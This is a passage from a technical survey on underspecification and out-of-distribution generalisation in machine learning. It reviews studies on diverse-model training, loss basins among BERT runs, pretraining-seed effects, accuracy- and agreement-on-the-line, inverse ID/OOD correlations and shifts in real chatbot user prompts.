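Repeated runs find only the members of *S* that the training procedure tends to return. To find others, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained several image classifiers together, adding to the usual penalty for wrong labels a second penalty when two classifiers relied on the same features.

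Teney and colleagues measured reliance with the input gradient, which lists how much the output changes when each input value changes slightly. In the two-feature model, this is (*w*₁, *w*₂). The additional penalty is cos² of the angle between two models' gradients, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) would therefore have a penalty of 0. On images, this penalty alone produced models that reacted to isolated pixels, so they added another that kept the gradients close to the ways real images vary. They learned these variations from unlabelled images, which should ideally include the kind expected in later use.

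One experiment tested the method on collages of four pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. All four pictures predicted the label perfectly in training, but only one did in each of the four test sets. The table compares standard training with the best of eight models from the new method, after a further round of fine-tuning.

| Picture that predicts the label | Standard training | Best of eight different models | Trained on such test data |
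|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | about 50% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | about 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | about 50% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Standard training always produced models that used the digit, the easiest picture to classify, and guessed when the digit was uninformative. This is a realistic version of the runs that all start at (0, 0). The data allowed at least four solutions, but a developer who varied only the seed would have kept getting the same one and seen no sign of underspecification.

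The same thing happened with medical images, where the task was to detect tumours in tissue samples from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Teney and colleagues took the internal features of a trained network and retrained only the final classifier. With standard training, accuracy at the test hospitals was 68.4% and hardly changed with the random seed. When they trained 12 deliberately different classifiers, the best averaged 81.6%. The network already contained the features needed for better accuracy, but standard training had not used them.

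Accuracy at the training hospitals did not show which classifier was best, so reaching 81.6% requires using labelled test images to choose it. A small number of these may be enough. Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, and accuracy on these correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on the rest. Labelling so few images takes much less work than labelling a new training set, but it requires knowing where the model will be used.

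Teney and colleagues also define a "degree of underspecification". It is the volume of the largest set of models that fit the training and validation data but almost always give different answers from one another on out-of-distribution inputs, divided by the volume of all models of that architecture. Taken literally, the definition doesn't work for tasks with two labels, because three models can't all give different answers to the same input. They also suggest a more practical measure, the number of independent models that fit the data, but leave its validation to later work.

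### Basins in the loss surface

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied how the models in *S* are arranged, using the 100 BERT runs on MNLI. For a pair of runs with weights *A* and *B*, they measured the MNLI error of the mixture *αA* + (1 − *α*)*B* as *α* went from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the error rises along the way, a barrier separates the two runs. Runs with no large barriers between them share a basin.

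The runs fell into two clusters. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Cluster | Runs | MNLI | HANS, lexical overlap wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 88 | 84.4% (0.2) | 30.1% (11.0) |
| Smaller | 12 | 83.9% (0.2) | 9.6% (3.3) |

The smaller cluster contains the bag-of-words models mentioned earlier, and more training would probably not have moved them out of it. Juneja and colleagues tracked models during fine-tuning on a second task, recognising duplicate questions. In the smaller cluster, models near the edge sometimes moved to the larger cluster, but those near the centre became more firmly settled where they were.

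The half-point gap on MNLI weakens the argument. It is more than twice the standard deviation within either cluster, so the models in the smaller cluster may simply be worse in general. Juneja and colleagues reply that the clusters separate more cleanly on HANS than on MNLI, and that models in the smaller cluster tend to do better on HANS pairs where the constituent heuristic is wrong. Better results on those pairs would not be expected from models that were merely worse, but they might come from models that made little use of phrases and clauses, because such models couldn't apply a shortcut based on them.

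The difference between the clusters accounts for only about 30% of the variance on these HANS pairs, calculated from the figures in the table, and the rest is variation within the clusters. On duplicate questions, the clusters differ by just 1.2 points on a test with scrambled word order, compared with 0.7 points ID. Separate basins are therefore only one way for equally good models to differ. In the two-feature example, all solutions lie on one straight line with no barrier along it, yet their predictions differ greatly after the shift.

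Even the two BERT clusters are separate only along straight lines. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between them along which the error on MNLI stayed almost constant while the error on HANS rose and fell. These paths pass through many other models that fit MNLI about equally well, many of which do badly on HANS.

### What the explanation predicts

Word overlap correlates with entailment in MNLI, so models learn to use it. This spurious correlation explains the failures but not the differences between runs, since all 100 BERT runs had the same training set. Underspecification can explain those differences, because the data also permit models that depend less on overlap, and the seed can change how much a run relies on it.

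It also predicts that developers can remove a bad dependence without lowering the ID score, which would be impossible in a structural failure. D'Amour and colleagues found a preliminary example in a system that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. Models from different training runs varied in how much they relied on the time of day when staff entered the data. When the team removed the time information and retrained the model, it did just as well on ordinary test records.

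Underspecification is less useful for predicting which behaviours will vary between training runs. Nearly every large network is underspecified in some respect, yet its runs may all agree, as with the collages. So although differences between runs are good evidence of underspecification, agreement is only weak evidence that the data settled the behaviour. Predicting whether runs will differ also requires knowing which solutions the training procedure favours.

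In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) tested how the data affect which rule a model learns. They trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. All the training questions were ambiguous. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes the same question whether the model moves the first auxiliary verb to the front or the main clause's auxiliary. The out-of-distribution test used sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only moving the main clause's auxiliary is correct. A model that had learned the correct rule would score 100%, and one that always moved the first auxiliary would score 0%.

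Some training sets also contained statements that the model only had to copy. Copying didn't show the model which verb to move, but it affected which rule the model learned. Without statements containing phrases like "the unicorn who doesn't sing", where a clause interrupts the main sentence, the model didn't learn the correct rule with any of the 50 random seeds. When all the copied statements were of this kind, the runs strongly favoured the correct rule. With some mixtures, such as one with 10% simpler statements, the runs that stabilised split between scores near 0% and near 100%, while others fluctuated throughout training. In every condition, nearly all the models scored perfectly on in-distribution inputs.

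The spread appeared when the rest of the data pulled training towards both rules; ambiguous data alone did not produce it. This may be why the BERT runs differed so much on subject-object swaps and hardly at all on passives, although nobody has shown that MNLI or BERT's pretraining text pulls training both ways. The experiment also suggests a remedy that doesn't require labelled examples of the new inputs, because the copied statements changed the rule the models learned without demonstrating it.

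### Does large-scale pretraining settle the matter?

Large and varied pretraining data includes many inputs in which the features that fine-tuning confuses occur separately, so pretraining on it might leave fewer equivalent solutions. The BERT results hint at this. RoBERTa, which was pretrained for longer than BERT, did much better on the HANS overlap pairs, and Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among its runs, although the barriers between them were about as high as those between BERT runs.

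D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier from scratch and fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger one pretrained on a much bigger collection of images. The table gives each classifier's mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Test | Trained from scratch | Pretrained and larger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images (ID) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
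| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low-contrast images | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Pretraining and a larger network raised the average score on every test, but reduced the spread of scores between runs on only one of the three shifted test sets. Two runs of the standard network gave different answers for 51% of the images of objects in unusual settings, compared with 25% for two runs of the pretrained network. Even so, overall scores on that set varied slightly more between pretrained runs. All the pretrained copies came from a single pretraining run, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of changing the pretraining seed.

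*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how similar next-word predictions were across pretraining runs, using five seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Early in training, all runs matched the general frequency of words, so their predictions were very similar. The predictions diverged as the models began to use context, even though each model was getting better at prediction. Later, the larger models' predictions slowly converged again, but the smallest models' predictions ended up about as far apart as they had been before training. The trained models' predictions were similar for common words and grammatical words such as "the", but for rare words they differed more than those of untrained models.

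This supports the idea that size narrows the set of solutions, at least on text like the training data, but it doesn't show that the models will behave alike after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* describes an experiment with two model sizes from the same family. After fine-tuning on invented facts about people, cities and countries, the models had to combine two facts learned separately. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across pretraining seeds at 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% at 410 million. The larger models were more accurate on average, but their accuracy varied more across seeds.

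The same work locates the cause in the models' internal representations. Its 278 small networks, described earlier, learned about cities, each identified only by a code, from statements such as the distance between two of them. Fine-tuning then taught the networks to compute angles between cities in the same region, either the Americas or the rest of the world, and the OOD test mixed the two regions. When the experimenters added each city's true coordinates to the network's internal signals, OOD accuracy rose from 17% to 90%. With shuffled coordinates, it stayed at 17%, although the networks still learned the fine-tuning task.

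The experimenters also trained two poor networks to imitate a good one. Copying its internal representation raised OOD accuracy after fine-tuning to 27% and 28%. Copying its predictions on pretraining text made the networks' outputs more alike but left OOD accuracy at about 7%. So two models can make much the same predictions in pretraining and still differ in what they will learn from fine-tuning. The copied representation still fell far short of the true coordinates, and the experimenters couldn't identify the property that makes a representation good.

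Reward models trained on the same data can also disagree on new inputs, even at 3 billion parameters. Developers train these models on human preferences to score a chatbot's answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task. Accuracy on held-out preferences varied by less than a percentage point. They then had the reward models pick the best of 16 new answers to a prompt, which shifts the inputs towards answers with unusually high scores, including those that a reward model overrates. At every size, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time. The disagreement was only partial, since random picks would differ 94% of the time and some of the answers may have been nearly equal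 in quality. But reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen answers clearly lower than the model that picked them did, and this gap did not disappear as the models grew.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports three runs that fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning in Greek. All three always did so, and at similar length, but the share of questions on which a run never gave its answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. The same training procedure determined the language of the reasoning but not how reliably the model followed the answer format. A conventional model of that size might vary less between seeds, because this one sends each word piece through only a few of its many subnetworks, which may amplify such differences.

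## Can one test score predict performance under a different shift?

When BERT runs score within about a point of one another on MNLI, that in-distribution (ID) score is little help in picking the run that will do best on unfamiliar inputs. But when models differ widely in quality, the ID score often predicts out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy very well. Success on one OOD test is a much weaker predictor of success on another.

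### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image classifiers, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested each one on held-out images and on images from another source, then plotted the two accuracies against each other. On many datasets the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The models generally did worse on images from the other source, but a model's accuracy on the held-out images was enough to predict how much worse.

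The line is clearest when both accuracies are transformed so that a gain of one point counts for more near 100% than near 50%. Miller and colleagues used the probit transform Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. Other researchers use the logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has a similar effect. The table gives *R*², the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

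| Training images | OOD test images | Models | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A later re-creation of CIFAR-10 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | A later re-creation of ImageNet | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

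Longer training, different settings or more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it.

A simplified case shows how such a line can arise. Suppose there are two classes, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, and each input is a list of *d* numbers scattered around *yμ* with normally distributed noise of standard deviation *σ*. A linear classifier with weights *θ*, scaled to length 1, answers with the sign of *θ*·*x*. For class 1, *θ*·*x* has mean *θ*·*μ* and standard deviation *σ*, so the classifier's accuracy is Φ(*θ*·*μ*/*σ*). Now let the shift change *μ* to *αμ* + *β*Δ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and change the noise to *γσ*. The new accuracy satisfies

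Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (*α*/*γ*) Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (*β*/*γσ*) *θ*·Δ.

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given *θ*. This makes the last term tiny, roughly proportional to 1/√*d*, so all the classifiers lie near one line with slope *α*/*γ*.

The argument fails if the direction of the shift isn't random with respect to the models. Someone who knows what the models rely on can choose Δ to make the last term large, and that term may then differ greatly between models. HANS is closer to this case because its makers designed it to test for shortcuts they suspected models of using.

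Some shifts that were not designed to make the models fail also produced no linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. On tissue samples from a hospital not in the training data, classifiers with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Adding plain random noise to the CIFAR-10 images gave an *R*² of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, *R*² rose to 0.93, as an extension of the simplified case predicts.

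### Effective robustness

A model may do well OOD just because it is good at the task in general. To remove that influence, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduces effective robustness, which is the distance of a model's OOD accuracy above or below the line:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − *β*(ID accuracy).

Here *β* is a function that turns an ID accuracy into the OOD accuracy expected from ordinary models. For the re-creation of CIFAR-10 in the table above, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted a line with slope 0.768 and intercept −0.287. For an ID accuracy of 95%, Φ⁻¹ is 1.645, the line gives 0.768 × 1.645 − 0.287 = 0.976, and converting back gives an expected OOD accuracy of 83.6%. Two invented models show how the measure works:

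| Invented model | ID accuracy | Expected OOD accuracy | Actual OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 83.6% | 82% | −1.6 points |
| B | 90% | 75.7% | 80% | +4.3 points |

Model B loses less accuracy under the shift, but model A is still more accurate on the shifted inputs, so A is the better choice for a user who cares only about those inputs. For this reason, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* adds a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy a training method produces. A method that turned A into B would have positive effective robustness but a relative robustness of −2 points. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

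More training data from the same distribution raises OOD accuracy without raising effective robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes this as a regular property of natural shifts in images, where effective robustness changes only when the distribution of the training data changes.

Scores are also strongly correlated across recent language models. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how well 80 base models, which have not been fine-tuned for a task, compress scientific papers and computer code. A model that predicts text well can compress it into less space. The rank correlation between compressed size and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions, was −0.88. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) looks for a better predictor in models' internal representations.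 One measure of their geometry had a rank correlation of 0.83 with OOD loss, but ID loss was a better predictor, and adding the geometric measure to a statistical prediction of OOD loss explained no more of the variation.

These correlations come from models of very different quality, and they don't hold among nearly equal models. The 100 BERT runs on MNLI differed by up to 1.2 points ID, which would correspond to about 1.4 points OOD on a line like the one for CIFAR-10. On HANS's subject-object swaps, they differed by up to 66 points. So an *R*² of 0.99 across a thousand varied models doesn't justify picking the run with the highest ID score.

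### Several lines in question answering

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) looked for such lines among more than 350 language models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. The ID dataset was SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The OOD tests were 15 other datasets, with passages from sources such as Amazon reviews, Reddit, news articles, film plots and medical papers. The score was F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one.

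Most models did worse on the other datasets. Those fine-tuned in the usual way, with a new output layer that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage, lay close to one line. The type of network made no difference to effective robustness, and model size made little. Training only a small number of weights left the models on much the same line, and so did two methods designed to improve robustness.

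Models that learned the task from a prompt, with no change to their weights, lay on a clearly higher line. Some received only the passage and question, while others also received a few solved examples (in-context learning). Models fine-tuned on a few examples to write out the answer, without a new output layer, also did better OOD than their SQuAD scores would suggest, although this advantage shrank with more training examples. The best fully fine-tuned model scored over 10 points more on SQuAD than the best model using in-context learning, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets.

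A SQuAD score therefore predicts OOD performance well among models that learned the task in the same way, but it can be badly misleading when comparing models that learned it differently. For example, one of those two best models scores clearly higher on SQuAD, but neither is clearly better under the shift.

The relation also varied among the 15 OOD datasets, which averaging them hides. On new questions about Wikipedia, scores hardly fell. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, a gain on SQuAD brought a smaller gain than elsewhere, and only two of the larger models kept the advantage of prompting. On DROP, which requires reasoning over a paragraph, fine-tuned models improved much faster once they had passed about 70 on SQuAD. A line fitted to the weaker models would have underestimated the stronger models' DROP scores.

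Awadalla and colleagues plotted only one run for each fine-tuned model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa again with other seeds and found no substantial difference in robustness on average, but this check is too limited to rule out differences on particular kinds of question.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Fitting the line for a new kind of input requires labelled examples of that input, and a team that has them can measure its model's accuracy directly. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line from how often two models agree on unlabelled inputs, which are usually much easier to get. This agreement is the same measure as the consistency of two BERT runs.

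The method has two steps. The team first measures agreement for many pairs of models, on ID and OOD inputs, and fits

Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) = *a* Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + *b*.

It then puts each model's ID accuracy into the same equation, with the same *a* and *b*, to estimate its OOD accuracy. This works if the lines for agreement and accuracy coincide. Baek and colleagues found that for neural networks, the two lines nearly always coincide if accuracy follows a line. Two re-creations of CIFAR-10 show a good case and a worse one. The last two columns are calculated from the fitted lines.

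| Test set | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | OOD accuracy at 95% ID, from accuracy line | From agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 87.9% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 83.6% | 87.6% |

Among the six main test sets with a strong linear trend, CIFAR-10.2 was the only one where the two slopes differed by more than chance would explain. The method's estimates of OOD error were off by an average of 2 points or less where agreement followed a line.

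If the points for agreement don't fall near a line, a team knows not to trust the estimate, and it can check this without labelling any data. On the tissue samples, for example, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line (the *R*² values were 0.26 and 0.23).

But agreement can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. Every BERT run got at least 96% of HANS's passive sentences wrong, so any two runs must have agreed on at least 92% of them, about as often as they did on MNLI.

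Fine-tuned language models start from the same pretrained weights and change only a little, so they may keep agreeing with each other OOD even when they are wrong. Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested three ways of making the models more diverse: giving each model a new output layer with different random weights, showing it the same examples in a different order, or training it on a different random tenth of the data. The table gives the average error of the resulting estimates, as a percentage of the true OOD score.

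| What differs between models | MNLI to SNLI | SQuAD to Amazon reviews | SQuAD to Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer's initial weights | 11.7% | 6.3% | 3.5% |
| Order of examples | 15.4% | 10.3% | 9.6% |
| Choice of examples | 15.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |

Only varying the output layer's random initialization reliably made the two lines match. When the researchers varied the order or choice of training examples instead, OOD agreement stayed too high, so they overestimated OOD accuracy. The source of diversity made more difference when they trained only the output layer, as they did for images. It matters less in full fine-tuning because the other weights change too, and it hardly matters in networks trained from scratch for many passes through the data.

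Saxena and colleagues also combined models from different pretrained families, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. After fine-tuning, the models all followed the same line. Errors in predicting performance on Amazon reviews and Reddit fell below 5%, compared with 7 to 35% for methods based on the models' own confidence. The researchers were surprised that models with different pretraining data followed one line, since image models with different pretraining often follow separate ones. The finding fits the results of Awadalla and colleagues, whose models also followed one line if they had learned the task in the same way.

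The method needs at least three models. It failed for pretrained models without fine-tuning, and nobody has proved when it must work. It also estimates a single average for the new inputs, which may hide a group of inputs on which every model fails.

### When a better ID score goes with a worse OOD score

A line can also slope downwards. Suppose that a reliable feature gives the right answer for 80% of inputs everywhere, and a shortcut gives it for 90% of ID inputs but only 10% of OOD inputs. A model that uses the shortcut on a random share *s* of inputs, and the reliable feature on the rest, will score 80 + 10*s* per cent ID and 80 − 70*s* per cent OOD. It loses seven points OOD for each point it gains ID, so a developer who picks the model with the best ID score among such models will get the one that does worst on OOD inputs.

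In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found a milder version of this in the tissue samples. They took ten networks pretrained with different seeds and retrained each one's output layer with ten seeds, for between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all the networks, classifiers with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy, although the differences in ID accuracy were small. The pattern became clearer when they added classifiers trained to rely on different features. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell.

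They also showed how earlier studies could have missed this. When they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, the downward trend disappeared, leaving a vertical band of classifiers with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. The networks differed in their general level of OOD accuracy, which hid the trend within each one. Studies that keep only the models with the highest ID score can also miss a trade-off, because they discard the models that could reveal it.

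Four out of five other datasets showed inverse relations to some extent. For language, Teney and colleagues cite a comparison of ways to modify training data. In that comparison, higher ID scores went with lower OOD scores on three natural language inference benchmarks, but with higher OOD scores in question answering, where the shifts were milder. Teney and colleagues suggest that inverse relations become more likely as shifts grow more severe, because more of the features that were useful in training become misleading. They can't estimate how common inverse relations are.

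Errors in the training labels may contribute to a negative correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled data together with many irrelevant input features can be enough to make the correlation negative. They also proved when this combination leads to a large OOD error for a linear classifier.

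One test set can even contain opposite trends. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded which OOD examples each model got right, then searched for the subset on which OOD accuracy had the most negative correlation with ID accuracy. For one dataset, they tested 710 models, from BERT to GPT-2, on labeling online comments as toxic or not. On a subset of about half of the 52,823 OOD comments, models with better ID scores tended to do worse. In a set of chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for all the OOD images and −0.60 for a subset containing 77% of them.

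The search was designed to find negative correlations, so it might have found them in noise. Salaudeen and colleagues tested the chosen examples on models not used in the search, and the correlation was still negative. Random subsets of the same size gave a positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong gave one near zero. The X-ray subset also contained more patients with conditions of the lining around the lungs. Not every dataset had a large subset of this kind. In one set of drawings and photographs, it made up only about 6% of the OOD images.

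In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues go further and argue that a benchmark with a clean upward line lacks the harmful shifts in spurious correlations that it should test. If so, researchers have found so many upward lines partly because of the tests they chose. But a test without such shifts can still represent the inputs some product will receive, and the line would be useful for that product.

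### From one OOD test to another

If ID scores can mislead, a natural remedy is to test a model on one OOD dataset and treat the result as a sign of how it will handle others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested that assumption with eight datasets for natural language inference. They fine-tuned models on either MNLI or SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and used the other seven datasets as OOD tests:

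- the other one of MNLI and SNLI;
- SciTail, based on school science questions;
- RTE, a general test of entailment;
- WNLI, which depends on working out whom or what a pronoun refers to;
- HANS;
- ANLI, which people wrote in several rounds to fool existing models;
- PAWS, with pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

The researchers removed all the neutral pairs, leaving two possible answers and a chance score of 50%. They tested three model families: OPT (released in 2022, 2.7 to 30 billion parameters), OLMo2 (2024, 7 to 32 billion) and SmolLM (2025, 3 billion). They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 32, 64 or 128 examples. The models answered "Yes" or "No" in words, so they needed no new output layer.

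The table gives mean accuracy over three runs for the largest model in each family after training on 128 SNLI examples. For each run, Boglioni and colleagues used the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the best ID accuracy.

| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B | SmolLM 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1% | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% | 90.5% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% | 62.6% |
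| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% | 73.9% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% | 76.3% |

The OPT checkpoints that scored 86.0% on MNLI did no better than chance on PAWS. The choice of test also changes which model looks best. The three models differ by less than two points in-distribution, but OPT leads by 14 points on SciTail and trails SmolLM by more than 26 points on PAWS.

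### Correlations after removing ID accuracy

Scores on two OOD tests may rise together during training only because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues measured accuracy at many checkpoints and computed partial correlations. For each OOD test, they fitted a smooth curve that predicts accuracy on that test from ID accuracy. They subtracted the prediction from the actual score at every checkpoint and correlated the remainders for each pair of tests. The remainder is a form of effective robustness whose baseline comes from other checkpoints of the same model instead of from other models.

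An invented example with four checkpoints shows why this matters:

| ID accuracy | Test A, actual | Test A, predicted | Remainder | Test B, actual | Test B, predicted | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 55% | +2 | 50% | 52% | −2 |
| 70% | 58% | 60% | −2 | 62% | 60% | +2 |
| 80% | 63% | 65% | −2 | 70% | 68% | +2 |
| 90% | 72% | 70% | +2 | 74% | 76% | −2 |

The actual scores on A and B have a correlation of 0.85, but the remainders have a correlation of −1. Whenever this model does better on A than expected from its ID accuracy, it does worse than expected on B.

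In the real experiment, the partial correlations followed no general rule. They did not grow stronger with model size, and neither training set gave consistently higher values. The table shows two pairs of tests for all eight models.

| Model | HANS and ANLI, trained on MNLI | HANS and ANLI, trained on SNLI | RTE and PAWS, trained on MNLI | RTE and PAWS, trained on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
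| OPT 6.7B | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.28 | −0.64 |
| OPT 13B | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| OPT 30B | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.72 | 0.49 | −0.99 | −0.58 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.78 | −0.02 | −0.93 | −0.12 |
| OLMo2 32B | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SmolLM 3B | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

For RTE and PAWS, the sign of the correlation depends on the model and the training set. Versions of OLMo2 7B that improved on RTE beyond their ID accuracy tended to get worse on PAWS, while versions of SmolLM that did so tended to improve on PAWS. HANS and ANLI were much more consistent, with 15 of 16 correlations above zero. Both tests were built to catch models that use shortcuts, which may be why models that improved on one tended to improve on the other. Some pairs of tests therefore seem to measure related abilities, but even the correlation between HANS and ANLI ranged from almost nothing to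 0.84.

### How far the result reaches

The correlations near −1 are less precise than they look. Successive checkpoints of one run are not independent, so if one score rises late in training while another falls, that trend alone can produce a very strong correlation. Some models had also barely learned the task. OLMo2 13B reached only 61.2% on MNLI after training on it, and all the OPT models stayed near 50% on PAWS, where most of the change between checkpoints may be noise.

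The fitted curves accounted for 62% of the variation in OOD accuracy on average, but some fitted badly. Pairs of tests with better-fitting curves tended to have higher partial correlations, so Boglioni and colleagues say that better curves might raise the correlations. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test sets in pretraining.

The small amount of training data is the biggest limit on what these results show about fine-tuning in general. With at most 128 examples and three runs, a model may not learn one consistent way of doing the task, and a model trained on all of MNLI might behave more regularly. D'Amour and colleagues' 100 BERT models give some reason to doubt this, since their scores on different stress tests were mostly unrelated even after training on the full set. But those models were small and are now old, and both experiments concern the same task.

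Newer models may generalise more regularly. OPT's OOD accuracy swung up and down during training, as Mosbach and colleagues had found in 2023, but OLMo2's did not. After training on MNLI, SmolLM had a positive partial correlation for all 21 pairs of tests. Boglioni and colleagues report that its average partial correlation was higher than that of OPT 2.7B, a model of similar size, whichever training set they used. Averaging the correlations they print for each pair supports this for MNLI (0.61 for SmolLM and 0.02 for OPT) but not for SNLI (0.12 and 0.14). After SNLI, 9 of SmolLM's 21 partial correlations were negative. SmolLM was clearly more accurate on most tests, but whether it generalised more regularly than OPT depends on the training set.

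### What "generalises" can mean

A claim that a model generalises is incomplete without the training data and the shift. OPT 30B appears to generalise well from SNLI when tested only on MNLI, but not at all when tested only on PAWS. The MNLI result is evidence that the model generalises to ordinary sentences from other sources, but not that it has learned what entailment is, because it fails when two sentences share most of their words but differ in meaning.

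Using several tests helps only if they differ in relevant ways. Scores on HANS and ANLI tend to rise and fall together, so high scores on both are weaker evidence of broad ability than high scores on two uncorrelated tests. Averages can also mislead. Over the seven OOD datasets, OPT 30B averages 64%, OLMo2 32B 70% and SmolLM 72%. A developer who saw only these averages would choose SmolLM, but OPT would be a much better choice for a product that handles school science questions.

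## What happens when inputs come from other users, places or times?

Researchers chose most of the shifts described so far, but a deployed model's inputs also change without anyone planning it, because new people start using the model, existing users change their habits and editors revise the texts it reads. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied such changes in real chatbot conversations. They found that models fine-tuned on one group's prompts nearly always performed worse on a second group's prompts than models fine-tuned on that second group.

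### Shifts in user prompts

The conversations come from WildChat, a collection of a million user queries sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. People got free access in return for letting researchers use their conversations. Seegmiller and Preum kept the English ones, removed exact duplicate prompts and used only the first prompt and answer of each conversation. That left 479,000 pairs, which they divided in three ways.

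| Kind of shift | How they divided the data | Training sets | Examples in each | Shift settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Twelve equal parts in order of date, called "months" | 10 | 10,000 | 64 |
| User group | When a user first appeared, and how many prompts a day the user sent | 8 | 10,000 | 56 |
| Place | Nine cities, states or regions, such as Tokyo and California | 9 | 5,000 | 72 |

They fine-tuned three base models (Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion) on each of the 27 training sets, producing 81 models. In each of the 192 settings, they compared one of these with an "oracle", a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on data from the target setting. For example, a model trained on prompts from Tokyo and an oracle trained on prompts from California both answered 100 other Californian prompts. GPT-4o then judged which answer was better or declared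 a tie. Both models were trained on the same number of examples with the same configuration, so the main difference was where their examples came from.

### Measuring the shift with MAUVE

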